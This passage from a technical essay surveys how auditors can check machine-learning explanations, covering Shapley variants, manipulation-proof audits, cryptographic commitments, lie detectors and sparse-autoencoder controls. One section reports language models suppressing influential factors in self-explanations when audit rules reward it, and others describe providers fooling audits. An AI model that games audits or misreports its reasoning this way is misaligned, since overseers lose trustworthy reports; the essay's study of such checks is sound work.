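Conditional values can stop describing the particular model, which is perhaps their worst drawback for a certifier. Frye and colleagues prove that as a model approaches the true probabilities, its conditional values approach a description of how well each feature predicts the label. They checked this on survey data about drug use by training 1,024 models, one for every subset of ten features, and measuring how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional values of a single model. Conditional values are therefore useful for learning about the data, but like the projected gradient, they can't show which of two interchangeable features a model uses.

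Using realistic inputs may also conflict with making explanations easy to read. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of Shapley methods for high-stakes decisions, analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to the version that treats every missing feature as independent, which produces the most unrealistic inputs.

### A compromise between the two versions

Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which draws probes by the marginal method but averages only over those in a realistic region. In practice, it filters out the other probes using a classifier trained to recognise unrealistic records.

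In the example with $f = x_1$, ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first for 4% of points, the marginal version for none, and the conditional version for more than 30%. Taufiq and colleagues then changed the model outside the realistic region. After this change, the marginal version ranked the second feature first for more than half of the points, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

Taufiq and colleagues also repeated Slack and colleagues' experiments on the COMPAS and Communities and Crime datasets. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most cases and never ranked an innocuous substitute first. The marginal and conditional versions ranked a substitute first more often than race. They had made the substitutes correlate with race, which explains why the conditional version credited them.

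This is encouraging, but the test favoured ManifoldShap, because the altered models changed their behaviour only outside the region the method treated as realistic. An auditor wouldn't know where an applicant had made a model's behaviour change, and she would also have to decide how large to make the region. A small region excludes more of the inputs where the model's behaviour is unconstrained, but it brings back some of the dependence on correlations that makes conditional values misleading.

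### How far the scores can move

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how much two models' explanations can differ. Their results cover methods that remove features and record the change in output, including SHAP. For two models $f$ and $f'$ with $d$ features, the Shapley values satisfy

$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f',x)\|_2 \leq 2\sqrt{d}\,\max|f - f'|.$$

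The conditional version takes the maximum over realistic inputs only, while the marginal version and any version with a fixed baseline take it over all inputs.

Suppose two models with nine features give probabilities that never differ by more than 0.01 on realistic inputs. Their conditional Shapley values are then at most 0.06 apart in Euclidean distance. If the models differ by as much as 1 on some impossible record, the bound for their marginal Shapley values is 6. That bound guarantees nothing, because each Shapley value of a probability lies between −1 and 1, so two sets of nine can never be more than 6 apart.

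Another of their results covers the cases in between. If a share $Q$ of the probes is realistic and all outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$, the two models' average outputs on the probes differ by at most

$$Q\,\max_{\text{realistic}}|f - f'| + 2B(1 - Q).$$

If the models output probabilities, their outputs can differ by at most 1, so $2B$ can be replaced by 1. If the models agree on realistic inputs and at least 90% of the probes are realistic for every set of known features, the averages differ by at most 0.1 and each Shapley value by at most 0.2. An auditor with a good test of realism could estimate $Q$ and work out how much the unrealistic probes might affect the explanation. In the lender's example, one of the two mixed probes was impossible, so the guarantee would be very weak.

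Lin and colleagues checked the theory with two logistic regressions whose first two features always had the same value. One model gave the first feature a weight of 5 and the second a weight of 0, and the other model did the reverse. Although the models use different features, their conditional Shapley values were nearly identical, which is the robustness that the theorem predicts. Their marginal Shapley values differed widely.

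Conditional values are also less stable when the input changes slightly. If the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, so does the marginal average. The limit for the conditional average is higher, $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the bound on the size of the model's output and $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features changes with the known ones. $M$ is zero for independent features and can be very large when one feature nearly determines another. Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative, and the actual changes in their experiments were smaller than the bounds.

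The bounds assume that the conditional averages can be computed exactly. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ sets of known features, each with its own, usually unknown, distribution. Frye and colleagues estimate the averages either with a model that generates the missing features or with a second model that predicts the original model's average output from partial inputs. Taufiq and colleagues think the second model is even harder to train than the original. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries large models pre-trained on tables for the same task.

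Any of these estimates can be wrong, and an applicant who supplies the estimate can make another choice in its own favour. A certifier could allow for the error if the scores came with reliable margins of error. But *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that shapr, a package with a broad range of conditional estimators, doesn't provide confidence intervals with established coverage guarantees.

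## The access and checks an auditor needs

An applicant benefits from a favourable explanation of its own model and can often produce one without falsifying anything. A certifier therefore has to check the explanation before relying on it, and how much she can check depends on her access to the model.

### Explanations between parties with opposing interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations can be useful in cooperative settings but fail in adversarial ones. The setting is cooperative when a company develops a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it, because the company wants its explanations to be as helpful as possible. It is adversarial when a bank has to explain a refused loan and would rather give the customer nothing to contest.

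People want explanations so they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and a false explanation doesn't help with any of these. But there is no single correct way to divide the credit for a complicated model's decision among its features, so nobody can prove a bank wrong if it picks the most convenient of several defensible explanations.

Their experiments give an idea of how much room this leaves. They found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German credit data, using an ordinary model. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. They support the second finding with plots of individual cases and don't measure how often it happens.

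Bordt and colleagues also say that an examiner must be able to run the model to find out whether an explanation has anything to do with it. Once she can run the model, they argue, she should test it for discrimination directly and ignore the explanations.

Certification is a little less adversarial than explaining a refused loan. Bordt and colleagues note that a provider has more reason to be truthful if it must keep dealing with the recipient, and a manufacturer returns to the same certifier with each new product. That should discourage outright lies, but it does less to discourage the manufacturer from choosing whichever defensible explanation is convenient, because that choice involves no false statement for the certifier to catch.

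Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) give the best technical reply in *ExpProof*. They accept the diagnosis but use cryptography to remove some of the provider's freedom. The bank first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each customer, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model, which reveals nothing else about the weights. LIME's random probes depend on one number that the bank committed to earlier and another that the customer sends with the query, so the bank can't keep rerunning LIME until it gets a result it likes.

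The proofs took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify for standard LIME on neural networks. But these networks had only two layers of 16 units, and LIME used 300 probes instead of the software's usual 5,000.

*ExpProof* prevents a bank from explaining a model other than the one that made the decision. The bank can still choose LIME because LIME suits its interests, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that it could train the committed model to give innocuous explanations. The system makes it possible to verify how the provider computed an explanation, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity that Bordt and colleagues describe.

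### Four levels of access

| The auditor has | She can verify | Still hidden | Is it the deployed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations for a sample of cases | Whether an explanation fits the decisions on similar cases, if the sample contains any | Behaviour on all other inputs | Only if the sample comes from real use |
| Queries | Behaviour on inputs she chooses | Rare triggers, and whether the answers are honest | She can compare answers with those that ordinary users get |
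| Weights | Gradients, recomputed explanations and randomisation tests | How the model came to be this way | She can compare the files |
| Training data and code | Whether the code produces the submitted model | Models and explanations the applicant tried and dropped | She can compare the files |

Auditors often get less access than they need. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe one such case. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved.

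### Checking explanations against decisions

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study the lowest level of access, where customers or a regulator pool the decisions and explanations that a company has given. They treat an explanation at $x$ as a region $R_x$ around $x$ together with a simple rule $g_x$ that imitates the model $f$ there. LIME and gradients fit this description, but SHAP doesn't, because it has no clear region. The explanation's local error is the share of realistic cases in the region where the rule and the model disagree:

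$$L(x) = P\big(g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\big).$$

To estimate this error, the auditor needs other cases in the same region. If the smallest region contains a share $\lambda$ of all cases, she needs a number of cases roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no auditing method can do much better in general. If a region contains one customer in a million, she needs about a million records to expect to find one other customer in it. Until she finds one, she can't rule out that the company made the explanation up.

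Regions can be far smaller than that. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation with a local error below 1/6 covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, as in the German credit data, that is at most one case in 1.2 billion. Real data are less extreme than this, and the approach can work for tables with few features when the explanations cover large regions, but it will not work for images.

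### Telling a misleading surrogate from an honest one

A surrogate model is easier to audit than a local explanation because it makes a prediction for everyone. In *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues ask when an auditor can tell that a company has chosen a surrogate to hide unfairness. Their auditor can run the surrogate and knows the model's decisions for a group of people who have complained, but can't run the model itself.

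Even an honest surrogate usually makes an unfair model look somewhat fairer. Suppose it approves a share $T$ of the people the model approves and a share $F$ of those the model refuses, with the same rates for men and women. If the model's approval rates for the two groups differ by $\Delta$, the surrogate's differ by

$$(T - F)\,\Delta.$$

With $T = 0.95$ and $F = 0.05$, a gap of 16 percentage points shrinks to 14.4 without anyone intending it, so a smaller gap does not prove deception.

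A deceptive surrogate makes different errors for the two groups. In the earlier example with a 16-point gap, the surrogate copies all the model's decisions except that it approves 40 more women. It wrongly approves 12% of the women whom the model refused and none of the men whom it refused. Shamsabadi and colleagues measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and raise an alarm if the divergence exceeds a threshold. In this example, it is about 0.13 with men as the first group.

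Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the detector with four kinds of model and two kinds of surrogate on three datasets. For a random forest trained on COMPAS, halving the gap shown by a decision-tree surrogate roughly quadrupled the divergence. They then considered a company that knows about the detector and looks for the fairest surrogate that stays below the threshold. For one COMPAS model with a gap of 21.4 points, the company could present a surrogate with no gap when the threshold was 0.2, and could reduce the gap to 10.7 points when it was 0.1. They call the detector robust, but hiding half the gap undetected is still a large gain for the company.

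The auditor can also calculate the model's own gap, which is 16 points in the example, from the decisions she needs for this test. The detector can help establish whether the company tried to mislead her, but she doesn't need it or the surrogate to find out whether these decisions were unfair.

### Queries that the provider can't see

Querying the model reveals much more, if the answers are honest. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to find fraudulent ads in its public Ad Library. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that turned up, which was cheaper than filtering scams systematically. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, use this case to show how a provider can manipulate an audit when it sees the auditor's queries.

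A provider that knows the audit set needs to falsify very few answers. Let $d$ be the gap in approval rates on the audit set, $\varepsilon$ the largest gap the auditor accepts and $n_{\min}$ the size of the smaller group. The provider has to change at least

$$(|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

answers. With 400 queries split equally between two groups, it can hide an excess of one percentage point by changing two answers.

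Their protocol hides the audit set inside a larger one:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate inputs.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers.
3. The auditor picks a random subset and retrieves only those answers, through a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval. She sends an encrypted list that marks the entry she wants, and the provider combines it with the whole table of answers without learning which entry she marked.

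The protocol assumes that the regulator can force the provider to take part and that the candidate set represents real use. The auditor also needs canaries, which are inputs whose true answers she already knows, perhaps because she submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the answer to a canary comes back changed, she knows the provider has altered it. The cryptography is fast, taking about 28 milliseconds per retrieval from a 128-megabyte table.

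Godinot and colleagues prove that a provider can pass with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if it changes

$$\left(|d| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) N_{\min}$$

answers, where $d$ is now the gap on the candidate set and $N_{\min}$ is the size of its smaller group. They present this as the cost of cheating, but the theorem only shows that this many changes are enough. It doesn't show that a provider who makes fewer will fail.

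The difference affects the calculation of how often canaries expose the provider. In the paper's COMPAS example with race as the protected attribute, the gap is 16.4 points and the auditor accepts half of that. She has 50 canaries, and the provider fails to recognise 80% of them.

| Provider's strategy | Answers changed | Chance of meeting the fairness limit | Chance that a canary exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
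| Audit set known, hide half the gap | 39 of 1,389 | Certain | 68% |
| Audit set hidden, hide half the gap | 78 of 2,778 | About even | 68% |
| Audit set hidden, hide the whole gap | 156 of 2,778 | Almost certain | 90% |

Godinot and colleagues compare the first row with the last and conclude that their protocol substantially improves detection. But the share of changed answers is the same in the first two rows, so a canary is equally likely to be changed in either. Detection improves only because the provider hides more of the gap to be safe. In all seven of their settings, the safety margin in the formula is larger than the gap the auditor accepts, so they assume that the provider removes the gap completely. In this example, a provider who calculated the sampling error directly could change about 94 answers and have an 80% chance of meeting the limit. The canaries would then expose it about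 75% of the time.

The protocol's more dependable benefit is that the provider can no longer be sure of meeting the limit by adjusting a few known answers. The protocol works poorly when one group is small. On a dataset of hateful posts where the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates, 50 canaries exposed the provider less than 3% of the time.

### Weights, training data and the deployed model

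A certifier with a copy of the model can run it on her own computer, so she doesn't need to hide her queries. She can also compute gradients and try as many inputs as she likes. For an aircraft component, she can record a fingerprint of the weights file and later check it against the file installed in the aircraft.

This is harder when the model stays on the provider's servers. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how commitments can tie the deployed model to the audited one by allowing each later answer to come with a proof that the committed model produced it. *NanoZK* (2026) applies such proofs to language models, and the verifier rejects an answer if the model's commitment doesn't match the expected one. To save time, the auditor may check the proofs for only some of the layers, but she must not reveal which ones until the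 provider has committed to all of them.

Luck and colleagues show that if a provider knows the audit data in advance, a certificate may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in service, even when the provider uses the same model for both. They recommend that the provider commit to its model first and that the auditor then test it on fresh data.

An auditor who has the training data and code can retrain the model, try other settings and check that the applicant implemented the explanation method properly. Bordt and colleagues point out that she still can't say which of several sound explanations is correct, or object to an unusual network design that performs well. She also needs the applicant to file a plan in advance, because the data and code don't include discarded attempts.

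### How much access helps

Goyal, Cen and Ho measured what auditors gain from more access, more data and more computing power. In one of three tasks, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 small neural-network classifiers, then trained other neural networks to detect the false responses. They scored these detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5.

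Detectors given only the model's yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, however much data they had. Adding the model's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. More queries improved the score up to about 100 per model. These results support giving auditors access to a model's internals, but even detectors given all of this information averaged only about 0.7.

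Access mattered much less for estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. A detector trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to hidden layers scored 0.90, while one trained on 100 transcripts with access to a single hidden layer scored 0.92. With the most data and full access, the average score was 0.99. It fell to 0.67 on kinds of lies the detectors hadn't seen in training, and more data sometimes made the result worse. An auditor who has validated a detector on one kind of dishonesty therefore shouldn't assume it will catch another. Goyal and colleagues plot the best of 64 runs at each setting, chosen on the test data, so their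 curves are somewhat optimistic.

### Checking explanations written by language models

A language model can also explain itself in words, for example by rating how much each factor in a question influenced its answer. An auditor can check a rating by replacing that factor several times and counting how often the answer changes. Each check takes several queries, so she may want to concentrate on the factors the model rates as important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that concentrating on these factors gives the model an incentive to leave factors out.

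Let $\Delta_j$ be the probability that replacing factor $j$ changes the answer, and $p_j$ the model's reported rating. The auditor estimates $\Delta_j$ from $n$ replacements and penalises the model by the squared difference between her estimate and $p_j$. The expected penalty for a factor she checks is

$$(p_j - \Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1 - \Delta_j)}{n}.$$

The second term comes from sampling error, and even a truthful model can't avoid it. With $\Delta_j = 0.5$ and three replacements, the average penalty for a truthful report is 0.083. If the auditor checks factors in proportion to their ratings, she never checks a factor rated 0, so the penalty for that rating is 0. If she checks the factor regardless of its rating, the average penalty for a rating of 0 is 0.333, which is higher than the penalty for a truthful report.

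Zhang and colleagues measured how much various factors influenced five language models on four sets of questions, including arithmetic problems and questions about social bias. They then calculated what an agent that maximizes only its expected score would report in 4,000 cases.

| How the auditor chooses checks | Result |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 63.1% of factors reported truthfully, 36.9% rated 0 |
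| In proportion, with a bonus for each reported factor that she checks | Irrelevant factors rated at about 0.39 |
| Regardless of the ratings | 100% reported truthfully |
| 10% regardless, the rest in proportion | About 98% reported truthfully |

The 10% share needs no extra checks, because the auditor reallocates checks she had already planned. Two other scoring rules gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues prove only that a large enough share makes truthful ratings better than rating every factor 0. They rely on the calculations to rule out partial distortions.

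Real language models followed these incentives when the prompt listed the expected reward for each report. They overwhelmingly suppressed factors under proportional checks and told the truth under independent ones. When the prompt only described the rule, they adapted much less. So current models might not exploit such a rule unprompted, but a company could teach a model to do so by training it on these scores. The checks also replace one factor at a time, so they miss factors that matter only in combination.

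Similarly, if a certifier tests only the features that the applicant's heat map highlights, the applicant has an incentive to submit a map that leaves out problematic features.

### An acceptance procedure

Suppose an applicant submits heat maps as evidence that its detector responds to the No Entry sign and not to the painted line beside it. A certifier with the weights, the training data and a plan filed in advance could run four checks.

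**The auditor recomputes the explanation maps** with her own software, on images and random seeds that she chose. This catches maps from a different model, lucky runs, hand-picked images and programming errors. It doesn't catch a network that the applicant trained to produce harmless-looking maps.

The auditor runs the weight-randomisation test on the applicant's own network, using signed attributions. The test detects an explanation method that ignores what the network learned, but not one that depends on the weights and still highlights the wrong part of the image.

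**The auditor plants a known dependence.** She trains some copies of the network on images in which only the painted line predicts the label, and others on images in which only the sign does. She removes the line from some images to confirm that the first group depends on it. An analyst who doesn't know which copies are which then tries to tell the two groups apart from the heat maps. Goyal and colleagues similarly trained 1,650 classifiers with a wide range of known gaps to test how well auditors could estimate the gaps.

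The results show how much evidence a clean map provides. Suppose the analyst reports reliance on the line for nine of ten planted copies and one of ten clean ones. If the certifier initially thought there was a 50% chance that the applicant's detector relied on the line, a clean map would lower that to about 10%. But she would want more than 20 copies. Even if the analyst had found all ten planted dependences, she could be 95% confident only that the method finds at least 74% of such dependences. To raise that to 90%, the analyst would have to find about 30 out of 30.

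This check catches a method that can't detect the dependence in question, even if the method passed the randomisation test. A method that passes this check may still miss a weaker dependence or one of a different kind, as the lie detectors did. The check also provides little evidence about a network that the applicant manipulated, because the certifier trained her copies honestly.

The auditor tests the claim directly by removing the line from images that show the sign, adding it to images that don't, and recording whether the detector's answer changes. If the answer changes for none of 300 randomly chosen images, she can be 95% confident that it would change for fewer than 1% of such images. Photographs of real signs without a line would be better evidence, because editing may leave artifacts that affect the network's answer. This check detects reliance on the line even if the applicant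 trained the network so that heat maps don't show it. It misses rare triggers, untested combinations and features that nobody thought to test. She should therefore reserve some tests for features chosen at random, whether or not the heat map highlights them.

Each failed check supports a different conclusion. If the recomputed heat maps don't match the applicant's, the certifier should ask which model the applicant explained and how. If the explanation method fails the randomisation test or misses the planted dependence, she should disregard the heat maps, but the detector may still be sound. If removing the line changes the detector's answers, the applicant's claim is false, whatever the heat maps show.

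## Explanations that could be checked as evidence

Some researchers would give explanations a larger role than the objections so far seem to allow. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) proposes explainability as a route to formal certification in engineering. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that doctors can benefit from explanations that only approximate a model. Both have some merit, but neither supports exactly the claim an applicant makes when it submits heat maps for its sign detector.

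### Attributions tested against physics

Vinuesa and colleagues compare explanation to structural inspection, because it can show why a model behaves as it does, not just how well it did on past tests. Under their framework, engineers would compare explanations with known physics, such as conservation laws and scaling relations. They would watch how explanations change in extreme or unfamiliar conditions, which might reveal a failure before it shows up in the accuracy figures. They would also treat inconsistent attributions as a sign that the model has too little information about a case. The article is a perspective, and the researchers don't try the framework on a system that needs approval. They also warn that explainability can be illusory and call for tests of faithfulness.

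Comparison with physics works best where a law fixes the right answer in advance. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ stops after a distance of $v^2/2a$. A model $f$ that predicts this distance from the speed should therefore satisfy

$$v\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial v} = 2f.$$

The left side is gradient times input. If it equals only 1.5 times the prediction at some speed, the model has the physics wrong at that speed, and nobody needs to judge whether the explanation looks reasonable.

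Integrated gradients would not reveal this error. If the baseline is zero speed and the model correctly predicts zero distance there, completeness makes the attribution equal to $f(v)$, whatever the shape of the curve. An engineer could also check for the error without attributions, by doubling the speed and seeing whether the predicted distance quadruples.

The comparison is much looser if an expert only checks that a heat map highlights physically meaningful regions. This check tests only plausibility, so an unfaithful map can pass it.

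Disagreement between attribution methods is a doubtful sign of uncertainty. The taxi warning $3x_1 - x_2$, for example, has three defensible attributions, although nothing about it is uncertain. Comparing one method's attributions across several separately trained models makes more sense, because those models may differ most where training data are sparse. An engineer can test either approach by checking whether predictions with inconsistent attributions have larger errors on fresh data. If they do, the inconsistency can serve as an alarm with a measured miss rate, even if the attributions are unfaithful.

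Vinuesa and colleagues describe a success of this kind in the control of turbulent flow. SHAP identified the most important structures in the flow, and drag measurements showed that a control algorithm targeting the mechanisms behind the drag did better than one targeting the drag itself.

### Explanations that help doctors

Critics of post-hoc explanations in medicine object that these explanations only approximate how a model reached its output. Hatherley and colleagues accept this but argue that explanations can still help doctors predict a model's behaviour, make better diagnoses and justify their decisions. In one study they cite, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw saliency maps as well as the model's output. The radiologists were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another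 study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. Other studies found that explanations made people rely more on automation, or made the human–AI team perform worse than it did without them. Hatherley and colleagues suggest countermeasures, such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see the model's output.

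The radiology study supports the claim that doctors who use this model with these maps are more accurate than doctors who use the model alone. A medical regulator could reasonably approve the combination on such evidence. But the evidence would be the trial, which tests the maps as part of the product. The result could hold even if the maps were unfaithful, so the trial wouldn't help an applicant show that its detector ignores the painted line.

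Hatherley and colleagues also ask why post-hoc explanations should meet a higher standard than human ones, since experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement. For certification, the comparison with humans is a reason not to rely on such explanations, because aviation authorities license pilots on training and tests rather than on pilots' accounts of their own reasoning.

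An example in their paper shows the risk of acting on an insincere reason. A manager rejects a proposal and cites the budget, but is really worried about their own role. The budget may be a good justification, yet finding more money wouldn't change the decision. Similarly, an engineer who repairs whatever an unfaithful heat map highlights may leave the fault in place.

### A landing system with readable components

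Valentin and colleagues, at Stanford, looked for evidence inside the network itself. Their network finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image, which a landing system can use to work out the aircraft's position. It is a vision transformer that cuts the image into 256 patches and computes a list of 384 numbers, $z_p$, for each patch $p$. A small final stage, the head, gives every patch a weight for each corner $k$ and places the corner at the weighted average of the patch centres $c_p$:

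$$(\hat{u}_k, \hat{v}_k) = \sum_p \alpha_{pk}\, c_p, \qquad \alpha_{pk} = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot z_p}}{\sum_q e^{w_k \cdot z_q}}.$$

They limited the head to about 1,500 parameters so that it couldn't do much computation of its own. Nearly everything it needs must already be in the lists $z_p$.

They then used K-SVD, an older alternative to the sparse autoencoder, to find 512 directions $d_j$, which they call atoms. Each list is approximately a weighted sum of at most eight atoms, $z_p \approx \sum_j x_{jp} d_j$. These atoms are the network's components, and they accounted for more than 90% of the variance in a held-out sample.

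Valentin and colleagues sorted the components by comparing how often each was active in images from four sources: a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite image services. All four show runways from an approaching aircraft, but in different visual styles. A component that is active about equally often in all four therefore probably responds to something they share, while one that is active mainly in one source probably responds to that source's colours or textures. They divided the standard deviation of each component's four activation rates by the mean, then labelled the half with the lowest values "content" and the other half "style". In a slightly curated selection of examples, content components responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and style components to rendering artefacts and background textures.

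The head's reliance on a component is

$$\text{score}_j = \|W d_j\| \times \mathbb{E}\,|x_j|,$$

where the rows of $W$ are the head's four lists of weights $w_k$. The first factor measures how strongly the head responds to the component's direction, and the second how active the component is on average. Content components received 82% of the total score.

Half of the components are content by definition, but the content components' share of total activity would be a fairer baseline for the 82% score than 50%, because the score also rises with activity. Suppose the head responds equally to every component, and that content components are active on 4% of patches and style components on 1%, with equal strength. Content would then get 80% of the score, although the head has no preference for it.

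The score can also count components that don't affect the output. If haze adds the same amount to $w_k \cdot z_p$ for every patch, the weights $\alpha_{pk}$ and the corners stay the same, but the haze component still gets a high score. A direct test would remove one component at a time and measure how far the corners move. Valentin and colleagues leave this test to future work.

The labels rest on the assumption that the four sources cover the range of visual styles. Valentin and colleagues point out that if all four show clear skies, a component that responds to clear sky would be labelled as content. So would a component that responds to grass colour, if the grass looks similar in all four.

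### A monitor built from 34 components

Valentin and colleagues also built a monitor that warns during flight if the network hasn't found enough of the features it needs. For each image, it averages the patches' lists using the head's own weights, breaks the result down into at most eight components and records which of the 512 are present. If $a_j$ is 1 when component $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability that the prediction is usable is

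$$\hat{p} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \leq 0, \quad \beta_j \geq 0,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Because of the two constraints, the monitor distrusts an image by default, and each component it finds can only increase its trust. A penalty on the sum of the $\beta_j$ sets most of them to zero. At one illustrative strength of the penalty, about 34 components remained, and 78% of those were content.

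The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 at telling images with a runway from images without one. The images without a runway were crops from the same photographs, with all four runway corners outside the frame.

This shows that a few on-or-off signals from inside the network are enough to tell whether a runway is in view. It doesn't show whether the monitor can detect a bad estimate when the runway is in view, which is probably the harder problem. On a typical approach, an error of more than two pixels may put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres, and the average corner error was above 1.9 pixels for half the test images. A more useful test would check whether the monitor gives lower scores to images with large errors.

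Valentin and colleagues call their conditions necessary because nobody can yet fully explain how such a network works. A network would fail them if it didn't separate content from style, or if it relied mainly on style, but a network that passes could still be unsafe. Networks that pass can also differ in accuracy. When Valentin and colleagues trained a second version of their network from scratch, it relied on content almost as much as the first (80%), but its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9.

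### Components of a random network

The randomisation test for heat maps has a counterpart for internal components. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had another language model describe each component from passages that activated it, and tested whether the description could be used to predict where else the component would be active.

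For the largest model, the scores with trained and random weights overlapped. Small models showed a clearer difference. Scores were close to chance only for a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared.

The likely reason is that text already has structure before a network processes it, and random weights preserve much of that structure, much as a random filter still outlines an object in a heat map. The random networks' components tended to respond to only one word or a few, which made them easy to describe. In the trained networks, components in deeper layers were less tied to particular words. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't prove that components reflect learning, but they don't claim that training adds nothing.

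Heap and colleagues cite an earlier chess study in which sparse autoencoders were considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that training made a less clear difference for text because concepts in text tend to be rare, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, needn't be. The results for text may therefore not carry over to runway images.

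Other researchers kept the trained network and randomised the directions instead. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed the directions at random values and let the rest of the autoencoder learn. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which concerns predictions about clinical trials, used completely untrained directions. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) did the same for a detector that uses a language model's internal activity to identify whether the model has had a certain kind of further training.

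| Work | Measure | Trained directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Accuracy at recognising a concept from one component | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| *SAE-Audit* | Expert-annotated clinical attributes matched | 58 | 19 |
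| *SAE-Audit* | Components that pass the harder of two naming tests | 25% | 4% |
| *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature* | Standard deviations from normal variation between runs | 15.9 | 16.4 |

Korznikov and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion than these rows suggest, because another of their baselines nearly matched the trained autoencoder on most measures. That baseline's directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. This control is weaker than it sounds, because a direction that meets that limit can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to almost any target. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the baseline could learn quite a lot. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against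 sparse autoencoders.

Their test on artificial data is harder to dismiss, because they generated the data from 3,200 known features and could check the results against them. The features differed realistically in how often each was active. Three of four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly those active most often. The 90% that Valentin and colleagues report for their components is the same kind of figure as the 71%, so it doesn't show that they found the features the network uses.

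The detector in the last row of the table is the closest parallel to the runway monitor. It worked just as well with random directions, so its success was not evidence about the trained ones. A runway monitor built from 512 random directions might also reach an AUROC of 0.96. If it did, the original monitor would still be useful, but its 34 components would no longer be evidence that the network represents runways sensibly.

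Valentin and colleagues report no such control, though their method especially needs one. They split the components at the median, so half of any network's components count as content, even if its weights are random. A certifier should ask for the reliance share and the monitor's AUROC both for a network with random weights and for the trained network with random directions, because only the difference from these controls would be evidence of learning.

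She should also ask whether the same components appear when somebody repeats the analysis. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, and 30% of the features in one large autoencoder recurred. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be more stable, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Repeating the analysis can also expose problems that automatic descriptions miss. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), components from a random network received high description scores but did not recur across seeds. Valentin and colleagues report averages over five seeds but leave a proper stability analysis to future work.

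A component that passes all these controls may still have no effect on the output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that up to 77% of the components that matched known features were causally inert in a poor autoencoder and 9% in an excellent one. That is another reason to remove components from the runway network and see whether the corners move.

### Rejections that a solver can prove

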